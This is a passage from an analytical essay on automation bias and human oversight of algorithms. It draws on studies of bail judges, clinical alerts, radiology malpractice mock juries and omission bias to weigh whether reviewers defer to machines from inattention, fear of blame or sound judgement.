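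The paper also tests whether paying people to think reduces deference. Three groups of 60 people had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted photographs with an AI system's help. The first group earned 6p for every right answer, however they reached it. The second earned 3p, plus a 3p bonus if they had worked the answer out themselves. The third earned 3p, plus a 6p bonus available only when the system's confidence was low. The first group accepted the system's answer without trying the task in 51% of cases, the second in 13% and the third in 20%.

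Incentives changed behaviour a great deal but accuracy much less. Accuracy was 64.3% in the first group, 63.2% in the second and 65.3% in the third. The paper reports these differences as statistically significant, but they are so small relative to the variation between people that groups of 60 could easily differ this much by chance. The largest gain came from the targeted bonus on photographs that people classify better than the system, where accuracy rose from 50% to 57%.

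Many participants also gamed the bonus by choosing to solve the task themselves and then entering the answer the system had already shown them. The rate was 45% with the flat bonus and 17% with none. Some of this was honest agreement, but participants said they did it for the money. A hospital that rewarded radiologists for reading scans "independently" could expect similar behavior.

### Making people answer for accuracy

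In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick used a simulated flight task and made some participants accountable for the accuracy of their decisions or for their overall performance. These participants followed fewer wrong instructions from the machine and missed fewer of the events it failed to announce. This is the strongest evidence against a simple blame account, because if fear of blame simply caused deference, people who had to answer for their decisions would have followed the machine more.

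A smaller experiment supports the same conclusion. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance* (2017), 52 students identified targets in simulated combat with an aid that was right 60% or 80% of the time. Those with the less reliable aid made more errors only if the researchers had not made them accountable.

Results from professionals are weaker. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) tested trained pilots in airline-type cockpit scenarios and found that accountability assigned by the experimenters had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check more and make fewer errors. Feeling accountable may have made them more careful, or they may have felt accountable because they were already careful. Pilots are also accountable for their aircraft every working day, so an experimenter's instruction may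 add little.

Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, raises a further doubt. In earlier experiments the researcher was in the room as an authority figure, and nobody knows how long the effect of accountability lasts. The results may therefore not apply to a radiologist reading her four-hundredth scan of the week.

The blame account can accommodate these findings because the participants were accountable for accuracy, so following a wrong instruction counted against them just as ignoring a right one did. In the threshold model, tripling the penalty for both errors leaves the reviewer's threshold unchanged but triples the value of a check. The check that was worth 0.27 on an alarm with a 10% chance of being real would be worth 0.81, which gives her more reason to check the alarm without giving her more reason to confirm it. Skitka, Mosier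 and Burdick did not test blame that falls only on dismissing alarms that prove right.

Their result also counts against the strongest form of the attention view. If fatigue alone caused deference, telling people that they would have to answer for their accuracy should not have helped. People evidently pay more attention to what they expect to answer for, at least for the length of an experiment.

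### Alarms that people ignore

In many workplaces, people dismiss too many alarms. Hospital software warns doctors when a prescription might interact with another drug or trigger an allergy. Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed the research on these warnings in 2006 and found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of them. In a 2014 study, Karen Nanji and colleagues examined more than 150,000 warnings to American doctors treating outpatients. The doctors overrode 53%, and only about half of the overrides the researchers assessed were appropriate.

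Frequent warnings seem to wear people down, an effect hospital staff call alert fatigue. Jessica Ancker and colleagues found in 2017 that primary care clinicians became about 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one they received during the same patient's visit. In a 1995 laboratory experiment, James Bliss and colleagues told people how often an alarm would be genuine, and most responded at roughly that rate, answering about a quarter of the alarms if a quarter were genuine.

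Matching responses this way is a poor strategy when threats are serious. In the screening example, a reviewer who did so would act on about 45 of the 543 alarms. If she picked those 45 at random, she would find only about four of the 45 real threats. A high override rate therefore doesn't prove that a reviewer is using independent judgement.

Drug warnings are a serious problem for the strong version of the blame account. When a doctor overrides a correct warning, the override is recorded and the patient may be badly hurt. Yet doctors routinely override warnings. They may do so because they rarely expect any single override to cause harm. Another possible reason is effort, because the warning appears after the doctor has chosen a drug, so overriding it takes a click while obeying it means starting again. If people choose whichever option is less work, they will agree with a machine in some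 jobs and ignore it in others.

Research on clinicians who use AI systems has found both deference and distrust. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026) reviewed 57 studies, ten of which described clinicians relying too much on AI systems or showing related biases. Others described clinicians who dismissed alerts or lost trust after seeing a system make a mistake. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (2026), a small study mostly of nurses, participants trusted wrong recommendations less than right ones but still accepted half of the wrong ones. The paper contrasts this with another experiment, in which 223 dermatologists relied mostly on their own judgement.

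People can also override a machine for good reasons, even in a job where a missed case brings public outrage. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call screeners use a risk score to help decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. A technical fault made the software show some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), by Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova, compared these with the scores the software should have shown. Screeners were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

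Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills ran a randomised trial of a similar tool. Giving child-protection workers access to the score reduced later hospital visits for children's injuries, but the workers did not simply investigate the children with the highest scores. In both places, the staff had details of the call that the score lacked, so their review was an independent check. This suggests that reviewers with good evidence of their own will not necessarily defer out of inattention or fear. The supervisor's signature may also have helped the Allegheny screeners by giving them someone to share the blame with.

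### Telling the two views apart

Most of these experiments cannot show whether deference comes from inattention and effort or from asymmetric blame, because they vary the machine's accuracy or the reviewer's experience but not the consequences of error. A better test would keep the caseload and the quality of the alarms constant and change only which errors have consequences for the reviewer.

Suppose three groups of reviewers handle the same 100 alarms at the same pace. One group loses pay for each real threat it dismisses, another loses pay for each false alarm it confirms, and the third loses pay for both errors in proportion to the harm they cause. If blame drives deference, the first group should confirm the most alarms and the second the fewest. If inattention drives it, all three should confirm about the same number, because higher stakes might make reviewers check more carefully but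 should not bias them towards either answer. A second experiment would keep the penalties fixed and double the caseload, which should increase deference much more if inattention is the cause than if blame is.

A researcher could also ask reviewers, just before they decide, to write down how likely they think a threat is. An inattentive reviewer who confirms a false alarm will tend to write down a high number, because she believes the alarm. A reviewer who is protecting herself may write 3% and confirm it anyway. The researcher would have to promise to keep these estimates out of the case file. Otherwise a patient's lawyer could use them later, and a reviewer who feared blame would have a reason to distort them too.

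## The case that deferring is often right

A third view is that deference is often the right decision, whereas the blame and inattention accounts both treat it as a fault. Misses may attract heavier blame because they do more harm, and someone who overrides a more accurate machine will usually make the outcome worse.

Whether a reviewer is too cautious depends on how much more harm a miss does than a false alarm. A reviewer who dismisses alarms only when the chance of a threat is below 5% is far too cautious if a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm. If a miss is 20 times as bad, her threshold is almost exactly right, because she should then dismiss an alarm only when the chance of a threat is below 1 in 21, or about 4.8%.

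The table returns to the example of 100 alarms and adds the cost if a miss counts 20.

| Overrides | False alarms acted on | Misses | Cost if a miss counts 4 | Cost if a miss counts 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 8 | 4 | 24 | 88 |
| 50 | 35 | 1 | 39 | 55 |
| 0 | 84 | 0 | 84 | 84 |

If a miss counts 20, she should still dismiss the 50 least likely alarms, which each have a 2% chance of being real. But if she dismisses 80, she does slightly worse than someone who confirms everything.

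A reviewer with no useful evidence of her own can rely only on the machine's track record. In the screening example, 8.3% of alarms were real, which is above the 4.8% threshold, so she should confirm all 543. To dismiss one, she would need a reassuring sign that is at least 1.8 times as common in harmless flagged cases as in real ones. She would also have to judge correctly how reassuring the sign is, and people often get this wrong.

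### Bail judges against an algorithm

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied 37,855 cases that 62 bail judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic American city between October 2016 and March 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant on facts such as age and prior arrests, and recommended detention for the riskiest 16%. The judges released 54% of the defendants the algorithm would have detained and detained 12% of those it would have released.

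A lenient judge will override many alarms because she accepts more risk, so her number of overrides doesn't measure her skill. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. For a judge who released 85% of defendants, they asked how many would have missed court or been arrested again if the court had instead released the 85% with the lowest risk scores.

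Some of those low-scoring defendants were in jail, so nobody knows what they would have done. To estimate this, the researchers used the court's shift rota, which assigned defendants to judges more or less at random, so all judges saw similar people. For all defendants below a given score, they plotted the share each judge released against the misconduct rate among those released. Some judges released nearly everyone in the group. Extending the line through these points to a release rate of 100% gives an estimate of the misconduct rate if everyone had been released. The researchers repeated this for a range of cut-off scores to estimate how the algorithm would have done at each release rate.

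They estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. Across all judges, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the algorithm. An estimated 69% did worse than they would have by releasing people at random, although the standard error is 14 points, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to nearly all.

The algorithm was only slightly better than chance. The estimated misconduct rate would have been 14.7% if the court had released everyone and 13.8% if it had released only the roughly 80% of people in the algorithm's lower-risk group. Most of the gap between the judges and the algorithm therefore comes from judges choosing worse than chance.

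These results are only partly about dismissed alarms, because by the paper's figures slightly more than half of the overrides were decisions to detain someone the algorithm would have released. The comparison also holds the release rate fixed, so it tests how well judges rank defendants by risk, not whether they release too many or too few.

The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues and had similar experience, but were less likely to have worked in law enforcement. Both groups used the recorded facts in much the same way. When the researchers built a model to predict each group's decisions from those facts alone, the predicted decisions led to almost the same rate of misconduct for both groups. The weaker judges did worse than their model, while the better judges outperformed theirs, which suggests that the better judges made good use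 of information the algorithm lacked.

The weaker judges were more likely to detain people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although neither fact predicted misconduct well. They set money bail more often, while the better judges more often ordered supervision or conditions relating to drugs and alcohol. The weaker judges also overreacted to other people's crimes. After a hearing for a defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, their release rate for other defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the better judges' rate hardly changed. The weaker judges may have feared being the next to release such a person, or the crime may have stuck in their minds.

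### A risk score that did not improve decisions

Even an accurate algorithm improves decisions only if people use its advice well. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) reports interim results from a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. At a first hearing there, a judge decides whether to require cash bail or release the person without a deposit. In a random half of 1,891 first-arrest cases, the judge received the Public Safety Assessment, a prominent American risk score, and a recommendation based on it.

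The trial was also missing outcomes, but randomisation solves part of that problem. The two halves of the trial should contain the same share of people who would commit no new crime if released. If the judge released more of these people when she had the score, she must have imposed unnecessary bail on correspondingly fewer.

Seeing the recommendation raised the judge's rate of agreement with it from 69.9% to 75.5% of cases. But it had no statistically significant effect on the rate of wrong decisions, either overall or for misses and false alarms separately.

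Following the score in every case would have imposed unnecessary cash bail on more people than the judge did, with no clear reduction in missed crimes. On these data, the judge alone is preferable to the score alone if unnecessary bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a new crime. For violent crime, an earlier version of the paper by Ben-Michael and colleagues (2024) puts this threshold at 0.35, so the judge is preferable even if a violent crime is nearly three times as bad as unnecessary bail. If it is worse than that, say 20 times as bad, the data don't settle the question. The researchers tested ratios from 1:100 to 100:1, and the score was not clearly better at any of them.

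The two studies seem to conflict, but both could be right because they used different cut-offs. Angelova and colleagues set the algorithm to release as many people as each judge did, whereas the Wisconsin trial used the score's own cut-off, which was harsher than the judge's. A score can rank defendants better than a judge does and still recommend bail far too often. A judge who thinks the cut-off is too harsh has good reason to override many of the alarms, but she should start with the flagged defendants who have the lowest scores.

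Other research also suggests that the gains from deferring to current risk scores are small. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, conclude that these tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions, and that there is little evidence on when overrides help or harm. They cite a review of six pretrial tools. Given one defendant who goes on to offend or miss court and one who does not, such tools score the first higher 64% to 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

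### How much worse a miss has to be

Whether deference is justified depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, and in bail cases the false alarm may be the worse error. Angelova and colleagues estimate that if judges matched the algorithm at their current release rates, there would be about 300 fewer offences a year, including missed court dates, saving $2.8 million, or about $9,300 per offence. Releasing everyone would free about 1,950 more people a year, worth $58 million in earnings and government benefits, or nearly $30,000 per person. On these figures, detaining someone costs about three times as much as an average offence. The researchers used the lowest available cost for each type of offence, so the true ratio may well be smaller. But a court would need very different figures to justify treating a miss as 20 times worse than a false alarm.

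A small reduction in misses can also bring a large increase in false alarms. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models check an AI assistant's restaurant recommendations against a user's requirements. No human reviewers took part, and half of the recommendations broke one of the requirements. Adding a reasoning trace, a detailed account of how the assistant had supposedly checked the recommendation, cut the models' misses from 1.4% to 0% but raised the share of correct recommendations they rejected from 39% to 60%.

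Out of 1,000 recommendations, half of them flawed, the trace would prevent seven misses and raise the number of false alarms from 195 to 300. It is therefore worthwhile only if one miss is at least as bad as 15 false alarms. In general, with π as the share of cases that contain a threat, a change that makes reviewers more cautious breaks even when

cost of a miss / cost of a false alarm = ((1 − π) / π) × (rise in false alarm rate / fall in miss rate)

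If the error rates stayed the same but only one recommendation in ten was flawed, a miss would have to be 135 times as bad as a false alarm to justify the extra caution. At one in a hundred, it would have to be nearly 1,500 times as bad. So the rarer the threats, the harder it is to justify extra caution. Suppose one woman in 200 at a screening clinic has cancer, and a stricter policy cuts the miss rate by two percentage points but raises the false alarm rate by one. The policy is worthwhile only if a missed cancer is at least about 100 times as bad as an unnecessary recall, a judgment some people would accept and others would not.

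The figure of 15 is very uncertain. A miss rate of 1.4% amounts to about four misses in 285 judgments, and with eight misses the break-even ratio would have been about half as large. The overseers also differed. The trace made three much more suspicious but had little effect on the other two, both Anthropic models.

### Rare failures and private information

A machine's average accuracy mostly reflects ordinary cases. Suppose a system is right in 95% of ordinary cases but only 20% of cases of an unusual kind, which make up 1% of the total. A reviewer working alone would be right 85% of the time on both kinds. If she always defers, she will be right 94.3% of the time, and if she overrides the system only in the unusual cases, 94.9%. That small gain could matter a lot if the unusual cases are the most dangerous ones. But she has to recognise them, and if she mistakes more than about 6.6% of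 ordinary cases for unusual ones, she will make more errors than by always deferring.

Deliberately caused failures are a bigger problem, because someone who has learned to fool the system can do it as often as they like. The system's record with people who weren't trying to fool it is then a poor guide to how reliable it will be. Technical faults can also make the record misleading. The call screeners in Allegheny County were useful partly because they followed the risk score less when a fault had made it wrong.

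Some reviewers also have information worth acting on. Angelova and colleagues estimate that misconduct was 1.5 percentage points lower than under the algorithm for the judges they classed as highly skilled, and 3.5 points higher for the rest. Requiring every judge to defer would probably reduce misconduct overall, but it would lose the better judges' contribution. A court might prefer to let only those judges override the algorithm. This is more feasible because judges' performance was fairly stable over time, but the estimates are too imprecise to identify each judge's skill reliably. More deference also doesn't guarantee better results. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* that misconduct rates changed little when judges facing re-election followed more of the algorithm's detention recommendations.

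Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) raise a different objection in *Triage Score*. A risk score predicts what will happen if nobody intervenes, but a good decision also depends on what will happen if somebody does. Two defendants may have the same high score even though drug treatment would keep only one of them out of trouble. A judge who can tell the two apart has good reason to treat them differently, even if the score is perfectly accurate. This may partly explain why the better bail judges did well. They ordered supervision and drug or alcohol conditions more often, so they may have prevented some misconduct as well as predicting it.

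### Reviewers who should always agree

If reviewers should agree with the machine in nearly every case, their review adds expense and delay and misleads the public into thinking that somebody checked. The honest course would be to automate the decision and tell the public that it is automated.

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 policy documents on human oversight, 23 of them proposed or enacted laws. Green concludes from the research that people cannot reliably do what these policies require. That conclusion is too sweeping, because the Allegheny screeners and the best bail judges are exceptions, but it fits most judges in the mid-Atlantic city.

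Green also argues that requiring human review can do harm. It creates a false sense of security, which makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty or controversial algorithms, and it lets agencies and vendors shift responsibility for errors onto front-line staff. For example, European data protection law restricts significant decisions "based solely on automated processing", which gives an agency a reason to involve a person even if she never changes a decision. She may then take the blame when the system fails, although following it was the best she could do.

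Green doesn't conclude that governments should let algorithms decide alone, because algorithms also make mistakes and cannot adapt to unfamiliar circumstances as people can. Green would require an agency to justify in writing why an algorithm suits a particular decision, with evidence that staff can oversee the algorithm effectively and that it improves their decisions. The public would have to review and approve this justification before the agency could use the algorithm. Adding a reviewer would not make an algorithm acceptable if it is untrustworthy or violates fundamental rights.

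Neither of the two court systems would easily pass this test. In the mid-Atlantic city, most judges' overrides made decisions worse, so the agency could not show that human oversight was effective. In Dane County, the agency could not use the interim results to show that the algorithm improved the judge's decisions.

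## Whether people blame an ignored alarm more

Under the blame account, a reviewer has reason to confirm alarms out of fear only if patients, jurors or journalists would treat her worse for dismissing a correct alarm than for confirming a false one. One of the best-known findings in the psychology of blame suggests they would do the opposite.

### Harm from acting and from not acting

Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm from acting as worse than equal harm from not acting. In 1990 the psychologists Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron asked people to imagine that their child had a 10 in 10,000 chance of dying in a flu epidemic. A vaccine would prevent the flu but would kill some children, and participants stated the highest vaccine death rate at which they would still vaccinate. Anyone who cared only about the child's survival would accept up to 9 in 10,000. *Reference points and omission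 bias* (Baron and Ritov, 1994) recounts that most people's limit was well below that. The limits of those participants averaged about 5 in 10,000, and some would accept no risk.

Critics doubt that such answers show a general reluctance to act, partly because people find it hard to name a tolerable death rate. *Omission bias in vaccination decisions* gave 103 students and 192 other adults the choice with the two risks balanced, and a clear majority chose to vaccinate. But the bias tracked real behaviour in one survey. For *Omission Bias and Pertussis Vaccination*, Asch, Baron and colleagues wrote to 200 subscribers of a magazine that had published articles for and against the whooping cough vaccine. Mothers who showed the bias tended to be more resistant to vaccinating.

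These experiments concern what people choose, whereas *Omission and commission in judgment and choice* (Spranca, Minsk and Baron, 1991) asked how people judge others. Its 57 students read about a club tennis player who wants to beat a professional who is allergic to cayenne pepper. In some endings he recommends a salad dressing that contains cayenne, and in another he keeps quiet while the professional orders it. He intends the harm either way, but 65% of the students thought the silence less bad, and only one thought it worse. When they imagined themselves on a jury, 34 wanted him to pay more for recommending the dressing than for keeping quiet, and none wanted the reverse.

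Another of their experiments is closer to a reviewer's choice. A patient has an infection with a 20% chance of causing brain damage. A treatment would prevent this but has a 15% chance of causing brain damage itself. A second version swaps the two risks. Forty-eight people rated the physician's options from −100 to 100. Doing nothing scored −38 on average when treatment was safer, and treating scored about −52 when doing nothing was safer, although both mistakes added the same five percentage points of risk. A few people preferred doing nothing when it was more dangerous. One of them wrote that with treatment "the blame would be yours if brain damage occurred".

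The finding has held up fairly well. Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020), in *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, repeated the tennis story and a second one with 313 Americans, each of whom saw only one ending of each story. Ratings of immorality still differed by almost half a standard deviation, so the bias doesn't depend on comparing the endings. *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (2022) combined 21 samples and found an average effect of about the same size, larger for blame than for decisions. The estimate was uncertain (0.14 to 0.77 standard deviations), and there were some signs that journals had favoured positive results.

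A miss usually looks like an omission, such as a radiologist not recalling a patient, while a false alarm leads to an action, such as a biopsy. Omission bias on its own therefore predicts *milder* blame for a miss. This is a problem for the blame account in medicine, but less so in bail hearings, where a judge has to issue an order whether she detains or releases.

### Duties, warnings and defaults

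A job that includes a duty to act makes it harder to excuse inaction. In *Social Roles and the Moral Judgment of Acts and Omissions*, Haidt and Baron (1996) described people who harmed someone either by lying or by deliberately withholding the truth, and varied whether the two were friends or strangers and whether one was the other's superior. Participants judged the lie more harshly than the silence, but the gap was smaller in roles that carried more responsibility. Finding tumours is a radiologist's job, so few people would describe a missed one as merely doing nothing. Her role should therefore bring blame for a miss closer to blame for a needless biopsy. Haidt and Baron did not report a reversal, however, so something else would have to make blame for the miss higher.

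People can also blame someone more because they are senior. Willemsen, Newen and Kaspar (2018), in *A new look at the attribution of moral responsibility*, had 209 people judge a manager and a technician whose company saved money by using a part that increased pollution. Participants blamed the manager more, even when the technician had made the decision and they saw the two as about equally responsible for causing the harm. A reviewer who appears to be in charge of a machine may likewise take the blame for its errors. That would apply to false alarms as much as to misses, so it doesn't explain why one should be worse for her than the other.

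The alarm itself probably matters more. Spranca and colleagues note that people often have good reason to judge omissions less harshly, because someone who fails to act may not have known better. A reviewer who dismissed an alarm can't claim ignorance, since the alarm had shown her where to look.

An alarm may also change which choice counts as acting. Baron and Ritov describe a 1992 experiment of theirs in which participants had to act to keep things as they were. Participants favoured the change, so they apparently preferred whatever would happen if they did nothing. Suppose a hospital's software books a recall for every flagged patient unless the radiologist cancels it. The radiologist then confirms an alarm by doing nothing and has to act to dismiss it, so omission bias would make the blame heavier if a patient whose recall was cancelled turned out to have cancer. Even if the software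 books nothing, an alarm might make confirming feel like the default and dismissing feel like acting.

This last step is an inference. The 1992 experiment changed what would happen if people did nothing, but it involved no alarms, and the mock-jury studies did not measure which choice jurors saw as acting rather than doing nothing. A researcher could test the idea by describing the same missed cancer under two kinds of software, one that books a recall unless the radiologist cancels it and one that books a recall only if she confirms it. Any difference in blame would come from the default, because the warning would be the same in both. Until someone runs this test, the simpler explanation for any extra blame is that a radiologist who was warned cannot plead ignorance.

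People also judge decisions by how they turn out, a tendency called outcome bias. In a 1988 study that Spranca and colleagues cite, Baron and John Hershey found that people rated the same decision as better or worse depending on its result, even when they knew everything the decision-maker had known. Hindsight bias is the related tendency to think, after learning what happened, that it was easier to foresee than it was.

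Both make dismissed alarms look worse. A reviewer may be right to dismiss 50 alarms that each have a 2% chance of being real, but on average one will be real, and a jury will hear about only that one. Only nine of Spranca and colleagues' 57 students showed outcome bias, perhaps because, unlike jurors, they saw the good and bad results side by side.

### The missed brain bleed and the missed cancer

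Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues published the full results of their brain bleed experiment in NEJM AI in 2025. About half of the 1,334 American adults they recruited read about the bleed, and the rest read about a radiologist who missed lung cancer in a patient who later died. They randomly assigned each person to one of five versions of the story and asked whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the share who sided against the radiologist for each version.

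| Version of the story | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI system | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI system also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI system also missed it, and jurors learned that 1% of its all-clears are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI system found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI system found it, and jurors learned that 50% of its alarms are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Dismissing an AI alarm raised the share of verdicts against the radiologist by 17 percentage points in the bleed case and 14 in the cancer case, compared with a group that read about no AI system. That comparison makes this the most direct evidence of an extra penalty for overriding, but the penalty is moderate. If the harm to a radiologist from a miss rose in the same proportion as the cancer verdicts against her, her threshold would fall only from 20% to about 17%.

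The harsher verdicts may reflect a reasonable inference rather than a bias. A radiologist who overlooks a bleed after a machine has flagged it had a better chance to catch it, so jurors may conclude that she was more careless, even though the patient's injury is the same. That inference should be stronger when the alarms are right more often. In Brown University's account, Bernstein says people tend to assume AI gets everything right. In the bleed case, learning that half of the alarms are false removed the whole penalty, roughly as we would expect if the harsher verdicts had rested on that assumption.

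Disclosing the error rate made less difference in the cancer case. It lowered the share of jurors who sided against the radiologist by less than six percentage points, which could easily be chance with about 136 people in each group. The researchers suggest this may be because jurors saw the two illnesses and their outcomes as differing in severity. In real screening programmes, far more than half of alarms are false, so disclosing the true rate might help a radiologist more than the rate in the experiment did, but nobody has tested this.

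Jurors were only slightly more lenient toward the radiologist when the AI system had also missed the abnormality, and the difference wasn't clear in either case. They were more lenient when they also learned that the system's all-clears are wrong only 1% of the time. The researchers think that any mention of error rates reminds people that mistakes happen. Jurors may also have reasoned that the bleed must have been hard to see if such a reliable system missed it.

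Disclosure reduces the penalty for overriding an alarm, but it may also reduce the penalty for missing what the machine missed. In the bleed case, the share against a radiologist who missed it along with the machine fell from 56% with no AI system to 34% with disclosure, a drop of about 40%. If her penalty for a miss fell by the same proportion, from 4 to 2.4, her threshold for acting without an alarm would rise from 20% to 29%. She would then be less likely to look into the threats that only she could catch.

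The same group's follow-up with 282 people, published in Nature Health in March 2026, kept the correct alarm but varied how the radiologist read the brain scan. In one version she read it once, after the AI system had flagged it. In the other she read it before seeing the system's result and again afterwards. She missed the bleed at every reading. According to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026), 106 of 142 people (75%) sided against her in the first version and 74 of 140 (53%) in the second. People were about 41% more likely to side against her after a single reading. Penn State's summary incorrectly gives this figure as "almost 50%".

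The 53% is close to the 56% for the group without an AI system in the earlier experiment, so reading the scan before seeing the alarm may cancel the extra penalty. But the follow-up had no group without an AI system. It also doesn't show why the verdicts changed, because the radiologist in the second version both formed her own view before seeing the alarm and read the scan twice. Jurors might have been just as lenient if she had done both readings after the alarm.

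### Extra blame or lost cover

Experiments with decision aids that predate modern AI have conflicting results on whether overriding the aid adds blame or only loses the protection of having followed it. In Pezzo (2006), *Physician evaluation following medical errors*, 166 medical students and 154 other undergraduates read about a doctor whose decision turned out badly. Doctors who followed a computer's advice, even against their own opinion, received less blame than doctors who used no computer. Doctors who defied the advice received about as much blame as those who used no computer. Pezzo thus found that agreeing reduced blame but overriding did not add to it, which is nearly the reverse of the 2025 result.

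Cover can lead to deference too. A reviewer who expects people to excuse a false alarm because the machine raised it faces a lower cost for confirming. If this cover is worth S to her, her threshold is

(c1 − S) / (c1 − S + c2)

With c1 at 1 and c2 at 4, an S of 0.5 lowers the threshold from 20% to 11%. An S of 0.8 lowers it to just under 5%, about as far as an extra penalty of 15 for a miss would. The reviewer's penalty for a false alarm is small to begin with, so even a little cover lowers the threshold considerably. But it is unclear whether Pezzo's result extends to needless action, because his scenarios concerned medical errors in general.

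The medical students in Pezzo's study were more lenient than the undergraduates, but they guessed accurately when he asked them how a layperson would respond. This matters because reviewers respond to the blame they expect. Some practising doctors also expect to be blamed. In *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, physicians worried about their legal position if their own assessment differed from an AI system's, for instance when a tool flags a patient as a suicide risk. One psychiatrist pointed out that trusting the machine would be no defence either, because the psychiatrist would still be at fault if the patient died.

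The most realistic of these experiments found the weakest effect on verdicts. Arkes, Shaffer and Medow (2008), in *The Influence of a Physician's Use of a Diagnostic Decision Aid*, sent a DVD of a malpractice trial to a national sample of American adults. A doctor had to decide whether to operate on a patient with possible appendicitis. In some versions he used a scoring system that recommended for or against surgery, and either followed or defied it. Jurors cared whether his decision fitted the symptoms. Using the score did not affect whether they found him liable, but those who found him liable wanted to punish him more if he had defied it.

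*Does Decision Aid Use Influence Malpractice Verdicts?* (2006), an earlier conference summary of the trial, reported that jurors were significantly more likely to find against a doctor who ignored a score that recommended operating. That is almost exactly the penalty for dismissing an alarm, but using the aid had no influence on the verdict according to the 2008 abstract, so it would be unwise to rely on the earlier claim. The result on punishment appears in both and comes from the 249 jurors, out of 655, who had already decided against the doctor.

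A person who agrees with a machine can still be blamed. In *Fumble! Anti-Human Bias in the Wake of Socio-Technical System Failures*, Avery tested two cases in which a machine hands a decision to a person and harm follows: a car crash and a racially biased bail decision made with an algorithm's help. Participants put most of the fault on the person, rather than on the machine, its developers or the company responsible, even if the person had little chance of doing well. When one human handed over to another, participants divided the fault equally.

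Other comparisons of blame for people and machines give mixed results. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) cites one experiment in which people blamed an automated driver less than its human partner when both had erred, and another in which they blamed automated drivers more than human ones. A reviewer may be able to shift slightly less responsibility onto a machine than onto a colleague. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) measured how much responsibility people assigned to an adviser whose selfish advice someone had followed. The average was 37.8 for a human adviser and 35.7 for an AI system, a difference too small to matter much in practice.

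### Following and rejecting treatment advice

The largest experiments concern treatment advice, which differs from an alarm because every patient gets some treatment and the doctor only chooses which one. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021), participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose doctor asks an AI system what dose of a chemotherapy drug to give. The system recommends either the standard dose or one five times as large. The doctor follows or rejects the advice, and the treatment harms the patient. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision, so a lower rating means a greater risk of liability.

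Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the study in 2023 with 1,202 American and 1,358 German adults, and over the following months with 248 German physicians. They included the physicians because German courts rely heavily on experts they appoint. The table gives the average ratings. The paper prints the Germans' highest score as 60.07, evidently a typo for 6.07.

| Doctor's decision | US public, 2020 | US public, 2023 | German public | German physicians |
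|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed advice to give standard care | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Rejected advice to give standard care | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Followed advice to give non-standard care | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Rejected advice to give non-standard care | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

All four groups thought rejecting advice to give standard care was less reasonable than following it. When the AI system recommended non-standard care, the doctor's choice made no clear difference to the three newer groups' ratings, while the 2020 group thought following the advice was slightly more reasonable. Legal scholars had expected the law's preference for standard care to make doctors wary of non-standard AI recommendations, but these ratings give doctors little reason to be wary.

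A doctor who rejects advice to give standard care departs from both normal practice and the system's advice, so the second row combines the effects of both. Comparing doctors who gave the same dose shows the effect of the advice more clearly. Among doctors who gave the standard dose in the 2020 study, those who went against the system's advice scored 1.22 points lower than those who followed it. The gap was also 1.22 points among doctors who gave the larger dose. The treatment and the harm were the same within each comparison, so the system's recommendation accounts for the whole difference.

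In the American sample from 2023, both gaps were only 0.42 points, perhaps because attitudes to AI had changed or the samples differed. The researchers excluded about a third of participants in 2020 and nearly half of the Americans in 2023, mostly for failing checks or not finishing. Among German physicians, going against the machine lowered a doctor's score by 0.76 points if she gave the unusual dose, but by only 0.24 if she gave the standard one, and the smaller difference could be due to chance. An expert witness may think that a doctor who follows normal practice doesn't need the machine's recommendation to justify her decision.

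Even the cleaner comparison can't separate extra blame for ignoring the AI from the protection a doctor gets by following it. The patient was harmed in every version, so the advice was correct when the doctor rejected it and wrong when the doctor followed it. The difference in blame therefore combines the penalty for ignoring correct advice with sympathy for trusting wrong advice. Separating the two would require a group with no AI system, which these studies didn't have.

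### Blame for a false alarm

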